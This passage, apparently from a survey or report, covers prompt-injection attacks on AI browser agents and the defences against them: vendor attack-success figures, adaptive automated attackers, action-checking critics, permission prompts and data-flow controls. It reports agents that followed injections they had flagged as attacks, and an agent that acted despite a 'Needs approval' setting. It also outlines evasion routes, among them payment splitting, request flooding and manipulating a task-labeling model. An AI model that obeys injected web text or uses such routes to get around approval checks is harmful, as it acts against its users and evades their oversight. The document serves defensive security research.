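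### Recognising an attack and following it anyway

Chen and colleagues also had fifteen models carry out the user's task on the attacked pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged that page as an attack when asked to classify it. Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.74% of pages, Opus 5.5 on 15.83%, Fable 5.1 on 12.66% and GPT-6 Astra on 1.59%.

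A model that can recognize an injection can evidently still fail to use that ability while working on a task. This is one argument for a separate classifier whose only task is to detect injections, even if it is built on the same model as the agent.

The percentages are much higher than the vendors' own results, but the researchers counted any movement towards the injected instruction, even adopting a tone or format that only the injection asked for. They also told the agent to finish everything without stopping for confirmation. In a stricter test, where the attacker's whole goal had to succeed, the original injections worked against Sonnet 5 on only 2.05% of tasks.

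### Anthropic's published browser figures

Anthropic has published attack success rates for its browser products since the first pilot of Claude for Chrome in August 2025. The table lists the main ones in order.

| Release | Attacker | Attempts | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for Chrome pilot, August 2025 | Anthropic's red-teaming, 29 attack scenarios | 123 test cases | 23.6% | 11.2% |
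| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Adaptive attacker combining known techniques | 100 per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Professional red-teamers' attacks, 129 scenarios | 10 per scenario | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Claude Opus 5, 2026 | The same 129 scenarios | 10 per scenario | 3.70% | 0% |

The last two rows come from the system card for Opus 5, the safety document released with a model, and cover the models with extended thinking on. In that card, Anthropic gives Opus 4.8's rate with auto mode as 0.08%, or one success in 1,290 attempts. Press reports had put Opus 4.8's rate with safeguards at 0.5%. Different safeguards or a revised test could explain the gap.

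Anthropic changed the test between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8, so the column without safeguards does not show a single trend, and the rise from 8.0% to 31.5% does not show that Opus 4.8 was worse. The newer test uses attacks from professional red-teamers, in environments chosen so that the agent always sees the attack. It also runs the model in Claude Cowork, while the Opus 4.5 figures are for the Chrome extension.

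The safeguards also improved. In the Opus 4.5 test, the older safeguards lowered the rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while the improved ones lowered it to 1.4%. The improved safeguards also lowered the older Sonnet 4.5's rate from 13.8% to 1.9%, so better classifiers contributed more to that release than the better model did. Auto mode checks outgoing actions as well as incoming pages, so rates measured with it reflect a different kind of defence from rates measured with page classifiers alone.

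Only the comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is like for like, and it shows a large improvement. Without safeguards, at least one attack succeeded in 81 of the 129 scenarios against Opus 4.8 and in 11 against Opus 5. In the same test, Claude Mythos 5 had an attack success rate of 29.7%, while the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate, 0.93%, so resistance does not simply follow from general ability.

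The 0% for Opus 5 is a strong result, but it doesn't mean attacks are impossible. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of scenarios, at the 95% confidence level. The scenarios are not a random sample, and a new type of attack could succeed more often.

The 0% does not apply to Claude Cowork users who have not switched on auto mode. They have the probes but not the classifier that blocks actions, and Anthropic left that setting out of the browser test. The test did include a setting without safeguards, but no user has it because Cowork always runs its probes.

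### What happens when the attacker tries again

An attack success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported results from Claude Opus 4.6's February 2026 system card for a test of computer use, in which the agent operates a graphical interface through the screen. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

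If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have risen much faster. Eight attempts with a 17.8% chance each would have given a 79% chance of at least one success, which the real attacker needed 200 attempts to reach. With 200 independent attempts, success would have been practically certain.

The likely reason is that attacks succeeded easily in some scenarios and failed every time in others. Anthropic's computer-use test in the Opus 5 card has 14 scenarios, and 11 out of 14 is 78.6%. If the Opus 4.6 test also had 14, repeated attempts eventually succeeded in 11 scenarios and never in the other three.

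The browser test of Opus 5 shows the same clustering. Its 3.70% rate represents about 48 successful attempts, all in 11 scenarios. In each of those scenarios, roughly four of the ten attempts succeeded on average. A user whose task resembles one of them faces a far higher risk than the overall rate suggests.

This matters when one attacker targets many people. Anthropic points out that a single injection on a public page or in a shared document can affect every agent that reads it. If the model is vulnerable to that text, many of its users will be vulnerable at once.

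### Comparisons between companies

The security company Gray Swan runs benchmarks that allow some comparison between vendors. On an earlier benchmark, the success rate of a strong attack against Opus 4.5 was 4.7% on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Rates for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 reached as high as 92%.

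Anthropic later stopped using Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark because its models were close to the maximum score. The replacement, the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked well against several models. Gray Swan built it with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and model developers including Anthropic.

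| Model | Chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

These results come from Anthropic, which helped to build the benchmark. It tested Claude without extra safeguards but tested the other models through their public services, which may have had some, so any effect should have favoured the other models. The attacks cover coding, general tool use and computer use, so the ranking may not carry over to browsers. The attacks also came from an earlier competition, and the attacker could not revise them for each model.

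When VentureBeat compared documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta around June 2026, only Anthropic gave an attack success rate for browsing. OpenAI had published one injection score for GPT-5.5, which covered known attacks that arrived through connectors to other services. Google had published no injection test for Gemini 3. Meta had published one for its Llama models, using AgentDojo, a general test of tool-using agents.

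This evidence only partly covers newer models. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes it as the company's most robust model yet on the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark. The test included a product feature that can pass a blocked request to Opus 4.8, so it does not measure Fable 5.1 alone. Chen and colleagues measured how well Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra detect injections and how often they follow ones they have flagged, but not how often attacks succeed in a real browser. None of these tests covers Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

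### Tests in which the attacker adapts

Like Wang and colleagues with SOPBench, Chen and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker can revise an injection. They started with injections from live websites and let an automated attacker rewrite them after each failure, for up to 64 attempts per task. Across 1,024 tasks and seven models, the original injections succeeded 0.49% to 4.00% of the time.

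After revision, the attack success rate was 30.66% against Sonnet 5, 65.23% against GPT-5.5 and between 78.81% and 95.41% against the other five models. Much of this success came from goals that only required the agent to give a particular answer. When the attacker needed to change something, such as a file or a message, the rate was 7.90% against Sonnet 5, 28.52% against GPT-5.5 and at least 59% against the others.

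BrowseSafe-Guard slowed this attacker but didn't stop it. The detector reduced the attacker's success rate against Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite after eight attempts from 78.91% to 60.35%, but after 64 attempts the reduction was only from 93.55% to 84.18%. Although it had blocked 94.53% of the original injections, it gave little protection once the attacker could learn from failed attempts.

A user might not notice such an attack, because the agent also completed the user's task in 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed something despite the detector.

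*MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for attacks more fully than the work of Chen and colleagues, whose team includes staff of a browser vendor. It comes mostly from Northeastern University, together with Mozilla. The system first let the agent carry out a normal task and recorded which parts of each page it paid attention to. It then placed an injection in a promising spot and ran the task again. If the injection failed, the system used the result to choose a different place or wording. All of this took place on copies of web applications in a closed test environment.

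The system found 44 attacks across four web applications, covering ten goals and three underlying models. Three of the attacks crossed from one application to another, and one was a phishing scheme aimed at an agent instead of a person. The figure of 44 is a count of successful discoveries, so it cannot be compared with a percentage from Anthropic. The result shows that software can find working attacks without a person choosing the page or writing the text.

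How well these results reflect ordinary use depends on whether a real attacker can practise beforehand. Anthropic argues that its tests deliberately give the attacker an advantage, because outsiders usually do not know how their target has set up the agent, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. Syros and colleagues assume that an attacker can run the same agent privately, study the traffic between it and the model, and plant only the finished attack on a real site. This assumption seems reasonable for a product that anyone can install. However, the attacker would not know the victim's exact task, accounts or previously visited pages, so an attack that works in private may fail against the victim.

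### OpenAI's case against relying on filters

OpenAI argues that filters on incoming text usually miss the most developed attacks. A classifier can learn to spot an obvious command, but a social engineering attack might look like an ordinary work email. The email might refer to a recent meeting, list some plausible tasks and say that the assistant already has permission to send employee details to a compliance system. Recognising the attack would require knowing that the meeting never happened or that the system is fake. OpenAI compares this to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. In 2025, outside researchers reported an attack of this kind that worked on ChatGPT in half of their tests.

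The high detection rates in BrowseSafe++ do not refute this. Chen and colleagues classed the wording of 37,095 of their 38,675 injections as explicit, 1,182 as indirect and only 398 as stealthy. Catching 98% of that collection mainly shows that a filter can recognise open commands. Most injections on the web today may be explicit, so the filter is worth having, but OpenAI is concerned about the few written by skilled attackers.

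Anthropic's low rates are a more serious challenge, because they come from attacks by professionals. But Anthropic got its 0% by combining a resistant model, a filter on pages and a check on actions, and the browser test does not separate their effects. In its computer-use test, the filtering probes alone reduced the rate from 7.14% to 5.11% for Opus 4.8, and from 0.54% to 0.25% for Opus 5. Training the newer model made a much larger difference than adding the filter to the older one.

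OpenAI's experience also supports training. The company says most attacks it sees against ChatGPT try to extract private information from a conversation, and most of those it knows about fail because the model refuses. In case an attack does deceive the model, OpenAI also checks whether information from the conversation is about to be sent to an outside party, which doesn't depend on anyone recognising the deception.

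## Checking each action before it runs

Training and filters sometimes fail, so vendors add a control that still works after an injection has fooled the agent. Security engineers call it mediation. The agent proposes an action, such as a payment, and the browser carries it out only if a separate component approves. That component can be another AI model, a fixed software rule, or the user. Chrome and Anthropic's extension use all three.

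### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

In Chrome, a second model built with Gemini, which Google calls the User Alignment Critic, checks the agent's proposed actions. Parker explains how it fits into the agent's loop.

The planning model reads the page and chooses the next step, such as adding a T-shirt to a shopping cart. Before Chrome carries out the step, the critic receives a description of it, but not the page itself. Chrome proceeds if the critic judges that the step serves the user's stated goal. Otherwise, the critic vetoes the step and sends feedback to the planning model, which looks for another way to do the task. After repeated vetoes, the planning model can hand control back to the user. A variant of the critic also checks each new site before the agent opens it, as part of Chrome's limits on where an agent may go.

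Parker does not say how many refusals it takes. Anthropic says its coding assistant, Claude Code, goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session.

The design had not changed by August 2026, when *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) described it again for Chrome's business customers. Neither account reports how many attacks the critic stops or how often it blocks a legitimate step.

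### What the critic gains and loses by not reading the page

An injection works only on a model that reads it. In the earlier example of an email with hidden instructions, the critic would see the proposal to forward messages to a stranger, but not the email itself. The user had asked for draft replies, so the mismatch would be obvious.

Parker claims that web content cannot poison the critic directly. It may still influence the critic indirectly, because the model that proposes each action has read the page. If the description of a proposed action includes the text to be typed, an attacker who controls the agent has some control over that text. Parker does not list what the description contains, so it is hard to tell how serious this risk is.

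The critic also loses context it sometimes needs. If a page gives a false price, the agent may put the wrong couch in the cart, but "add the couch to the cart" still matches the user's goal. A button marked "Continue" might open the next page of a form or complete an order, and only the page may show which. The critic is therefore best at catching actions unrelated to the task, and is much weaker against an attacker whose actions fit it.

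By contrast, the automatic check on each action in Anthropic's Chrome extension can use the latest screenshot, according to *Use Claude in Chrome safely*. The screenshot makes the check more likely to identify what a button does, but exposes it to whatever the attacker put on the screen. Anthropic can also keep a copy of the screenshot in its record of the check, which reduces the user's privacy.

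Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides some evidence of how much a model-based check adds, from an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers gave Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex the same simple browser tools and ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attacks succeeded in Codex's Full Access mode and 5.83% in its Auto-review mode. Against the newest Claude models, an average of 0.09% succeeded without safeguards, which left little for auto mode to improve, and none succeeded with auto mode on. The tests did not include the safeguards in either company's own browser extension, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

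### History: the dual-model pattern and CaMeL

The critic draws on two older designs, whose history *CaMeLoT* (2026) recounts. In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed using one model to plan and act and a separate, quarantined model to read untrusted content. CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, has the planning model write its plan as a short program. Ordinary software runs the program, labels every piece of data with its source and permitted readers, and checks those labels before each tool call. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), CaMeL was much more secure than spotlighting on the AgentDojo benchmark, with a fairly modest loss of usefulness.

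Chrome's version is looser than CaMeL, whose planner never reads untrusted data. Chrome's planner reads web pages, and only the critic is shielded from them. A browser agent can rarely write its whole plan in advance because it does not know what the next page will contain. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the dual-model pattern to agents that operate a screen, but leaves out CaMeL's rules on where data may go.

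### When Chrome asks the user

Chrome asks for confirmation before the agent opens certain sensitive sites, such as those for banking or personal medical information. This check is deterministic because Chrome recognises the sites from a list, but it won't ask for confirmation if a bank is missing from that list.

Chrome also needs the user's permission before it signs in to a site with Google Password Manager. The model has no direct access to the stored passwords, so an injection cannot make it reveal them. But protecting the password does not limit what the agent can do in the account once Chrome has signed in.

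Parker promises only that the agent "will try to pause" before purchases, payments and messages, and either get permission or ask the user to finish the step. No list can identify every button that buys something, so a model has to identify these steps. Berschadski goes further and claims that Chrome requires human approval before any high-stakes action, but does not explain how Chrome recognises one.

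### Per-site permissions in Claude's extension

When Anthropic began its Chrome pilot in August 2025, users granted access site by site, and Claude asked them before publishing, making a purchase or sharing personal information. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes the three modes the extension now has.

In the manual mode, Claude asks before each action, and the user can allow it once, allow everything on that website, or refuse. An older version of the side panel instead asks the user to approve a plan and a list of sites. In the automatic mode, which is the default in the newer side panel, Claude's safety check reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as unsafe, and Claude asks the user when necessary. After repeated blocks, Claude returns to asking about every step. In the third mode, "Skip all approvals", actions run without an automatic check.

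Even when a user has given Claude permission for a whole site, it asks before downloading a file, entering potentially sensitive information or granting an authorisation. It also asks before opening financial sites. Users can revoke a site's permission in the settings. The password manager 1Password can fill in a login without the password entering Claude's context.

Anthropic also lists actions that Claude may not take even with the user's permission, including purchases, permanent deletions and "completing instructions from emails or web content". The last of these describes a successful prompt injection. Software cannot block it without first recognising the injection, so enforcing the rule depends on the same model judgement that an attacker is trying to defeat.

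The table below sorts the main checks. Google describes only its site list as deterministic, and the other entries are inferences from how each check appears to work.

| Check | What triggers it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome, sensitive sites | The site is on a list | A fixed rule |
| Chrome, saved passwords | The agent needs the password manager | Probably a fixed rule, since the model cannot read the passwords |
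| Chrome, purchases and messages | The step looks consequential | A model noticing |
| Claude, site permissions | The user has not approved the site | Probably a fixed rule |
| Claude, file downloads | A download is about to start | Possibly a fixed rule |
| Claude, sensitive information | The text looks sensitive | A model noticing, at least in part |
| Claude, automatic mode | The action looks unsafe | A model noticing |

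A permission setting does not always do what its name suggests. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot sometimes acted without asking even when its permissions were set to "Needs approval", for example to create an email draft. ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser and opened Gmail without asking, although ordinary ChatGPT had to ask first. OpenAI's newer cloud browser asks by default before using a website, so the result for agent mode no longer describes the current product.

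### The Cognitive Firewall

*The Cognitive Firewall* (Lan and Kaul, 2026) describes a prototype built at eBay that combines filters with a check on actions. A component called the Sentinel runs in the user's browser and looks for text that the page hides from people. A cloud model, Llama 3 8B, then looks for manipulation and writes a plan. Finally, the Guard compares each outgoing request with a list of permitted sites. If the user's task only involves reading, the Guard also blocks requests that would change something.

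The researchers describe their test set as 1,000 adversarial samples, but 32.2% of these were ordinary tasks, leaving 678 attacks.

| Stages switched on | Attacks that got through |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Sentinel | 86.9% |
| Sentinel and cloud model | 39.2% |
| Sentinel, cloud model and Guard | 0.88% |

According to the abstract, local checks missed 86.9% of semantic attacks, which rely on persuasion or false authority. In the results, however, that figure is the share of all attacks missed. The Sentinel blocked 89 attacks, which Lan and Kaul describe as visual. If all 89 were visual, it missed every semantic attack and 151 of the 240 visual attacks it was designed to catch.

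The Guard did far better, blocking 259 of the 265 attacks that reached it. This is good evidence for putting a fixed check right before the action, although the researchers never tested the Guard alone. They also seem to have counted every unblocked attack as a success. Real agents refuse many injections, so the 100% baseline success rate without the firewall is too high.

The "adaptive" result of 0.67% represents two successes in 300 attempts. Lan and Kaul assumed that the attacker knew how the defence worked, and they tested three strategies chosen in advance: breaking the injected text into tiny pieces, wrapping it in polite business language, and trying to send data to a permitted site. The attacker did not revise an attack after it failed. Repeated revision made attacks far more successful in the tests by Chen and colleagues, so a preset list is a much easier test, and the 0.67% is best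 read as a result for these three strategies only.

Both successful attacks used business language, and they exposed a weakness in the Guard. Its rules are deterministic, but they depend on whether a model has labelled the task "read-only" or "read-write". The attacks got the model to choose "read-write", so the Guard enforced the wrong rule. Taking the label from the user, or from a model that never receives page content, would remove this particular weakness.

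With all three stages on, the system took about half a second on average and wrongly blocked 1.7% of ordinary tasks. Lan and Kaul suggest asking the user about ambiguous cases, but this would help only if the user reads the question.

### Approval fatigue

People who face many approval requests may start approving them without reading, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. When the Chrome pilot began, Willison (2025) objected more broadly in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* that it was unreasonable to expect ordinary users to make good decisions about these risks.

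Anthropic has the largest body of evidence, though it comes from coding. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably safe, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence that users miss dangerous ones. To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

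The decline fits fatigue, but even fresh testers missed about five in six dangerous commands, so something else must account for most of the failures. Some testers may not have understood the commands, or may have cared less because the code wasn't theirs. People may do better at checking a browser agent's actions, because a request to buy something is easier to understand than a line of code. The results also come from Anthropic, which published them to justify making auto mode the default.

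Before a small usability study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) asked 16 users of AI agents about their habits. Only three said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. Clicking it once can remove the protection from later actions too.

Anthropic has responded by asking users for approval less often. On October 22, 2026, it announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

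### Predicting what the user would allow

Software could also learn a user's preferences and answer some permission requests for them. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea.

Researchers asked roughly 205 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant. Each person answered 20 questions about sharing data with a tool, choosing to always share, share this once, refuse this once or never share. In five questions, the assistant also asked for data that the task did not need.

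Almost all participants (97%) overshared at least once, giving more data than a task required. They shared unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed it was necessary, but refused 62.5% of the time when they recognized that it wasn't.

The researchers then built a model that predicted each person's decisions from their earlier answers and from the answers of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time. When the model answered only with high confidence, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it covered just 25.9% of requests and left the rest to the user. For a new user with no earlier answers, accuracy was 66.9%, and it rose to 77.7% once the model had answers from one to four tasks.

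The test used only "always" and "never" answers, and 5,244 of the 7,563 were "always". A program that approved every request would therefore have been right 69% of the time, making it more accurate than the model was for new users. At full coverage, the model also approved 15.2% of the requests that participants would have refused.

Accuracy here means agreement with the user, so a model that learns from people who overshare will overshare too. The decisions also concerned imagined tasks and covered only data access, not purchases or deletions. The approach might save users some routine questions, but it is a poor defence against an attacker who makes a harmful request look like one the user usually approves.

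The UW Security and Privacy Research Lab's *Security, Privacy, and Safety for Agentic AI Systems* lists a follow-up project, Janus, that compares six designs for a permission assistant. Its tests with simulated users showed that a rule drawn from one decision may not suit a later case.

### Fewer requests, tied to consequences

Asking for approval less often does not help much by itself, though a common reply to the fatigue objection is that software should ask rarely and explain what will happen if the user agrees. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

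| | User decides on every action | Model screens actions first | User sets rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The participants who received the most approval requests blocked the most unrequested actions. The screening model correctly referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, but people approved 46% of them. Participants who set their own rules mostly chose "ask" (114 of 140 rules), then still approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when the agent asked.

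Eighteen requests may be too few to cause much fatigue, so Yan's results don't show that fatigue is unimportant. The extra actions were not attacks, and some participants may have been happy to get the lounge pass. Yan also assigned some people directly to the group that set rules, which weakens the comparison. Still, a model can flag exactly the right actions and achieve little if the user approves them.

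In simulations, *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found that sending users fewer approval requests helps only when the remaining requests cover the actions that matter, though this result depends on assumed rates of user fatigue. A simulated attacker who flooded the user with requests always succeeded when the software set no limit on them, and still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time in most designs with a limit. Another attack avoided approval by splitting a payment into small amounts. Capping the total reduced that attack's success rate from 100% to zero.

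The content of the approval request also matters. Some products ask "Allow this action?" with no context, which leaves the user essentially guessing, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Even an accurate description can mislead. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. An injection leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The request seems harmless because the recipient is correct and the file name looks normal. The paper's improved request repeats the user's instruction and shows that the file came from the raw invoices.

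Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions. They approved 55.0% of the unsafe actions when shown a conventional request and 24.2% when the request explained the consequence. With a plain log that listed the same facts in time order, they approved 32.5%, so most of the improvement came from having more information. Stating the consequence lowered approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this benefit is uncertain because the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

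With the better requests, the median decision took 33 seconds, twice as long as with the conventional request, and participants approved slightly fewer legitimate actions. A half-minute delay is reasonable before a bank transfer but not before every click, so it makes sense to save these requests for actions with serious consequences.

Agents can also reduce the number of decisions by asking users to approve a whole plan. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but the difference suggests that they read them. However, Claude's newer browser side panel no longer asks users to approve a plan before work starts.

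A detailed approval request is useful only if the details are true. Current browser confirmations take their wording from the model or from labels on the page, and *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) warns that an attacker can influence both. It proposes a browser that works out the real action from the page's underlying code and displays it in a part of the window that the page cannot alter. Just before acting, the browser checks that the action is still the one the user approved. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that requests should also show whether the user can undo the action.

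## Limiting which sites and data the agent can combine

An agent can leak private data through a series of steps that each look harmless. Suppose a user asks an agent to check a bank balance and then reply to a comment on a public forum, where an attacker has planted instructions. A check that reviews one action at a time could approve reading the bank page, opening the forum and typing a reply, because the user asked for all three. It could approve even a reply that contains the account number, because the text alone doesn't show that the number came from the bank.

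Some controls limit which sites an agent can use together, or track where its data came from. Chrome has such a control, and researchers have built several stricter prototypes.

### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

Chrome normally keeps websites apart, but an agent has to work across them. Google addresses this with Agent Origin Sets, which Parker describes as two lists of origins that Chrome keeps for each session. The agent can read content from the read-only origins, and it can also click and type on the read-writable ones. Chrome can withhold everything else from the model, including pages open in other tabs.

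A gating function decides which of the planning model's proposed origins go on the lists, based on whether the user's task needs them. Like the User Alignment Critic, it receives no untrusted web content, but a hostile page might still influence which origins the planning model proposes.

The lists also apply to frames. If a frame's origin is not on a list, Chrome leaves the frame out of the page that the model receives, so a person might see a banner advertisement that the agent does not. Roesner and Kohlbrenner worried about a malicious advertisement on a webmail page, which this would stop if the advertisement is in a frame.

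If the agent tries to open a new origin during a task, a variant of the critic checks its relevance before Chrome adds it to the list and loads the page. The same critic checks any new origin that a page sends the browser to by itself. Chrome separately checks web addresses that the model writes, since an address can carry private data. For tools outside the web, Chrome distinguishes calls that read from calls that write and checks that each suits the task.

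### A recipe, a grocery shop and a bank

One of Google's examples is an agent that collects ingredients from a recipe site and fills a shopping cart on a grocery site. Suppose the user also has their bank open in a third tab. In the full design, the recipe site would be read-only, the grocery site would be read-writable, and the bank would be on neither list.

| Data from | Data to | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
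| Recipe site | Grocery shop | Yes, the task requires it |
| Grocery shop | Grocery shop | Yes |
| Grocery shop | Recipe site | No, the agent cannot click or type there |
| Bank | Either site | No, the agent cannot read the bank's page |
| Either site | Bank | No, the agent cannot act there |

An instruction injected into the recipe's comments could not make the agent read the user's bank balance or transfer money, but it could make the agent add an expensive item to the cart, because the agent can read the comments and use the shop. The user can weaken the separation by sharing the bank tab with Gemini. The planning model can then use the bank's data and might type it into the shop's site.

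The first release tracked only the read-writable set. For the agent to use the recipe site, Chrome would presumably have to put it in that set, which would also let the agent type there. An injected comment might then cause the agent to copy the user's delivery address from the shop into the recipe site's comment box.

Google has not publicly said whether it has since added the read-only set. In January, Bawa wrote in *Q4 2025 Summary from Chrome Security* (2026) that Google was still building its new defences and hoped to share more details as it released them. Chrome's auto browse feature launched on January 28, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). By April, Google was tuning the defences based on real use, according to Bawa's *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* (2026). In August, Berschadski repeated that Chrome limits the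 agent to origins relevant to the task, but didn't mention separate reading and writing permissions. None of these accounts reports attack success rates for the origin sets or how often the sets interrupt legitimate tasks.

### SOPGuard: asking before data moves to another site

SOPGuard prompts the user before the agent writes data from one origin into a page from another, but it doesn't restrict where the agent can go. Wang and colleagues built it into BrowserOS, the open-source browser where they had used SOPBench to measure such leaks.

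When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the content with a label for its origin. When the agent produces something new, such as a summary, SOPGuard prompts the agent's own model to identify which stored items it used, and the new text inherits all their labels. An average of several bank transactions would therefore carry the bank's label, even though the figure doesn't appear on any of the bank's pages.

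Before the agent types into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with the page's origin. If any label differs, SOPGuard pauses the agent, shows the two origins and asks the user to approve or deny the action.

A simpler system would label each new piece of text with every site the agent had visited, so after one visit to a bank, it would interrupt the user whenever the agent typed anything on another site. Wang and colleagues found SOPGuard's method much more accurate. They measured accuracy by the overlap between the predicted and correct origins, with 1 as a perfect match. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI o3 scored at least 0.955 with two to ten origins, while the smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored lower.

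SOPGuard reduced BrowserOS's violation rate on SOPBench to zero, including in the cases with no attacker. This means that no forbidden write went ahead without the user's approval. If the user approves a write, the data still moves, but Wang and colleagues no longer count it as a violation. SOPGuard's protection therefore depends on users refusing the requests they should, which they often fail to do.

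SOPGuard made no statistically significant difference to task scores on four benchmarks, and tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer. On three of those benchmarks, BrowserOS scored only 16% to 53% even without SOPGuard, so they are a limited test of how much the control hurts performance. On the fourth, which used SOPBench's pages, the agent completed every task with and without SOPGuard. In real use, people would also need time to answer the warnings.

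SOPGuard's weak point is that it relies on a model to work out where new text came from. Wang and colleagues tested injections meant to make the model attribute private data to the attacker's own page. Handwritten injections barely raised the violation rate, and automatically refined ones raised it slightly after many more attempts. The effect was small partly because SOPGuard looks up the label without using the model when the agent copies stored text exactly. The researchers acknowledge that stronger attacks may be possible and that SOPGuard may work less well with weaker models.

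### ceLLMate: limiting the requests a browser can send

*CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents ceLLMate, a system that restricts what an agent can do on each website by checking HTTP requests, the messages a browser sends to a website's server. These requests usually have a definite meaning, such as "place order", whereas a click could mean almost anything. When the researchers tried blocking an agent from opening a site directly, it got there through a search engine instead, but a rule on requests applies however the agent reaches the page.

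The website publishes an "agent sitemap", which lists requests and what they do. The website's developers, a company's administrators or a trusted third party then write policies that allow, deny or set conditions on these actions. When the user describes a task, a model chooses the websites the task needs and the smallest suitable set of policies. This model receives the user's request and the policy descriptions, but no web pages, so an injection cannot influence its choice. The user confirms the policies, which stay fixed unless the user changes them.

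A policy might allow orders on Amazon up to $50. An agent could get around that limit by placing two orders for $49, so ceLLMate can also limit the number of orders.

Meng and colleagues tested three models on 209 shopping, travel and software tasks. Each model chose the correct policies at least 94% of the time in every category. Some errors gave the agent too much access, and others left it unable to finish the task. For example, one model confused a wishlist with a shopping cart, so it allowed the agent to add items to the cart but not to the wishlist.

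The attack test assumed that the attacker already had full control of the agent. Scripts attempted 12 attacker goals, including deleting projects and giving the attacker access, on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. ceLLMate blocked all of them. This is a strong result for those actions, but the test covered only one website and two simple user tasks, commenting on an issue and upvoting it. Every attack also needed an action that those tasks did not require.

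A set of 11 page visits took 13.93 seconds without ceLLMate. ceLLMate added about one second (7.25%) with 100 sitemap entries and about two seconds (15%) with 300. Meng and colleagues did not measure how many tasks an agent could complete under ceLLMate. They argue that existing benchmarks are unsuitable for a broad test of security and usefulness.

### SPIDES and information-flow control

Information-flow control labels data and uses the labels to decide where the data may go and what it may influence. An integrity label records whether the data comes from a trusted source, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. When software combines data, the result is untrusted if any part of it is, and only people or sites allowed to read every part may read it. For example, text based on a stranger's review and a saved card number would be untrusted, and only the user and the shop could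 read it.

SOPGuard applies a simple form of this idea by giving each origin one label. SPIDES, which Zverev and colleagues developed partly at Microsoft, labels individual elements of a page. The user lists the sites whose operators they trust, and those operators label their own content. SPIDES treats everything on other sites as untrusted and public.

The agent starts with only trusted, public information in its context. SPIDES replaces everything else with placeholders, so on a shop page the agent would receive the product heading but not a stranger's review or a card number. The agent can pass a placeholder along without reading the hidden content. It can also send that content to an isolated model with no tools and receive the answer as another placeholder. If the agent has to read the content itself, it can reveal the text behind the placeholder, but the content's label then applies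 to everything the agent does for the rest of the task.

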